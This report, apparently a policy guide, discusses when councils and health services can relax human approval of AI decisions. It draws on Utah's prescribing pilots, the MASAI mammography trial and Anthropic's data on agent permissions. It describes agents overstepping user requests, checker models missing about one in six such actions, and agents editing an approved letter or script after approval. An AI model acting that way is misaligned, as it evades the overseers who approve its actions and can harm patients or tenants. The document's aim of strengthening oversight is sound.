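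Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Its own physicians do the reviews, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it needs high agreement to reduce the reviews. Outside checks should therefore come before the reviews are relaxed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the results for the state.

### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

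Breast screening offers much stronger evidence about removing a human check. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's scores and the areas it had marked as suspicious.

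A trial of AI-supported breast screening dropped the second reading for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support. The AI-supported group had 338 cancers detected, compared with 262 in the standard group, and the share of false alarms was almost the same.

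Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. A better test is how many women receive a cancer diagnosis between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was no worse by that standard, but not that it was better.

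In an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram from 55,581 women, and Dembrower and colleagues (2023) then worked out how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found. One radiologist with AI would have found 261, and two radiologists would have found 250. MASAI is better evidence because it actually removed second readings.

Utah's pilots go further than MASAI because they remove the only approval before a prescription goes out, the physician's. The MASAI trial supports removing a second opinion from lower-risk cases, which for a council might mean dropping a second officer's signature on awards to people with steady wages. It provides little evidence about removing the first officer.

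Comparing how often two methods make a rare error takes a lot of evidence. The MASAI trial needed about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up to compare rates of cancer diagnosed between screenings. At the standard group's rate, 500 women would have about one such cancer, far too few for a comparison.

### When approval should return

Any limit calculated from past cases is reliable only while the software and the cases stay the same. An organisation that relaxes approval should therefore decide in advance which events will reinstate it. In Utah, companies must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI must then stop acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

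These reasons to restore approval all arise after something has gone badly wrong. Approval should also return when the model is replaced with a new version, before anything goes wrong. The 500 clean cases came from the old version, and the new one may fail on a type of case that the old one handled well. The organisation can shorten the new approval period by running both versions on old cases and having reviewers study those where the answers differ. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. A change to the instructions, the tools or the data the model receives can have the same effect as a new version, so it needs the same test.

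New kinds of case should also go back to approval, even if familiar ones don't. Utah's pilot does this at the start by keeping a separate count for each group of medicines. A council could treat couriers paid per delivery as a new group, or put all claims with fluctuating wages back under approval in January, after the Christmas overtime.

A rise in errors is harder to recognise because small samples vary by chance. Suppose a council reviews 100 random claims a week, normally finds one error, and restores prior approval whenever it finds four or more. At the normal error rate, chance alone will trigger this rule about once a year. If the true error rate jumps to 5%, there is a 74% chance that the council will restore approval after the first week's review. If the rate only doubles to 2%, this will take about seven weeks on average. The council could combine several weeks of results to notice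 smaller changes sooner.

Reviewers take longer to find a fault when they check a smaller sample of decisions. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a new fault makes ten of them wrong, and physicians check a random 10%. There is a 35% chance that the sample contains none of the ten.

Restoring approval also requires enough staff. If officers have been checking 5% of claims, checking all of them again means twenty times as much reading. A council that has moved those officers elsewhere will have to let a queue build up or keep using software it no longer trusts. It should decide which before the problem arises, and a queue is usually safer for refusals than for urgent payments.

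### Approval requests from agents

An agent can ask for approval dozens of times in one task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks before it edits a file or runs many kinds of commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The company was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people read requests less carefully as the requests become more frequent.

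Most requests may be harmless, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. To measure fatigue, someone would have to plant harmful requests and count how often users approve them. Still, a person who has just approved thirty harmless commands has little reason to expect that the next one will delete something.

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that newcomers let Claude Code take every action without their approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

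Interrupting the agent when needed, instead of approving each step, may be reasonable, but the figures don't show that it catches as many mistakes. Someone who approves each step has less need to interrupt, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Interrupting also comes too late for an action that takes effect at once.

One way developers now reduce the number of permission requests is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can change only certain files and reach only certain websites. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. This works because the person approves the boundaries once, and a program enforces them for every action inside.

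Another method has a second model check each action and block those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked. In Anthropic's March tests of this method, called auto mode, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few examples the true share could be about 9% to 30%. If the checker blocks an agent repeatedly, the agent must stop and ask the user. Auto mode is clearly safer than approving everything automatically, but with a miss rate near one in six, it is not reliable enough to replace an officer when an action could lead to someone losing their home.

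The checks on an agent should depend on what each action does. The agent can read files and write drafts freely. It can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as correcting an address in the council's records, and log them for later review. It must wait for approval before any action on the council's list, such as refusing a claim. The triggers described earlier should stop even a normally harmless action.

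Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could leave very few requests. Anthropic estimated in the February study that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents through its developer interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would make eight requests per 1,000 actions, and the user could read each one properly. The estimate came from a model's classification of the records, so an organisation would still need its own list of consequential actions.

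### Approving an exact version

An approval is useful only if the agent does what the person approved. Suppose an officer approves a letter awarding £90 a week. Before the letter goes out, the agent finds another payslip, recalculates the award as £70 and updates the letter. If the system records only "letter approved", it will send a decision that no officer has seen.

The program that sends letters can prevent this by storing a digital fingerprint of what the officer approved, a short code calculated from the content that changes if even one character does. The fingerprint should cover the recipient, the amount and any attachments as well as the text. If it no longer matches just before sending, the program should block the letter and request a new approval.

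For software, the approval has to include the code that will run. Otherwise, an officer could approve a command to run a clean-up script, and the agent could then edit the script and run the same command with a different effect. GitHub, a platform where software teams share code, can similarly cancel a reviewer's approval automatically when someone adds new changes.

The facts behind an approval can change too. Under Doctronic's agreement, the AI checks for this by comparing the label on a patient's pill bottle with the latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the dose or schedule differs, the case goes to a clinician. A council could similarly cancel an approval if a new document arrives before the letter goes out, and give every approval an expiry date.

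### The case for keeping approval

Many doctors object to Utah's plan to relax review. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt to the Doctronic pilot because of side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that in staged pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

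Rare but serious errors are the best reason for concern. Suppose one renewal in 5,000 causes severe harm. Physicians who review Doctronic's first 1,250 cases in a group have a 78% chance of seeing no such renewal. If the service later handles 100,000 renewals a year, about 20 patients a year will be harmed. The average error rate could still be low, so the decision to relax approval has to depend partly on the worst mistake the AI could make. Nolla's restriction to acne creams and gels therefore probably protects patients more than its first 100 approvals do.

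Requiring approval for every renewal also has drawbacks. Patients who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine, and a physician who approves hundreds of correct renewals in a row may miss the wrong one. Automation bias is likely to be worst when errors are rarest. Keeping approval to catch an error that occurs once in 5,000 renewals makes sense only if the reviewer has a realistic chance of recognising it, for example because recent blood tests are on the screen.

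Reviewers can also lose the skill they would need if approval before the action had to be restored. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Officers who only read a weekly sample of finished decisions would get less practice than these doctors, who were still examining patients every day.

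The separate assessments that a council needs to measure the software's error rate can also protect this skill. They are better practice than reading the model's assessments, because the officer has to choose the earnings period instead of agreeing with one already given.

Responsibility becomes less clear when a person no longer approves each action beforehand. In Utah, every AI prescription goes out under a named physician's licence, even if no physician has read it. Nonalgorithmic reports the medical researchers' concern that a complaint could involve the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. The state replies that patients keep all their legal remedies and that companies must insure themselves or carry malpractice cover. These measures can compensate a patient after an injury, but they don't give the physician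 a chance to stop the prescription.

Utah's office applies a stricter standard as harm becomes more serious and harder to undo, and it has kept controlled drugs, emergency care and unstable patients out of its prescribing pilots. A council could apply the same reasoning to individual actions. It can correct an underpaid award after a weekly check, so a good record is enough to relax approval for awards. For refusals that may lead to eviction, even after 500 cases without an error, about six in every 1,000 could still be wrong, and a later check may find them only after the tenants have lost their homes.
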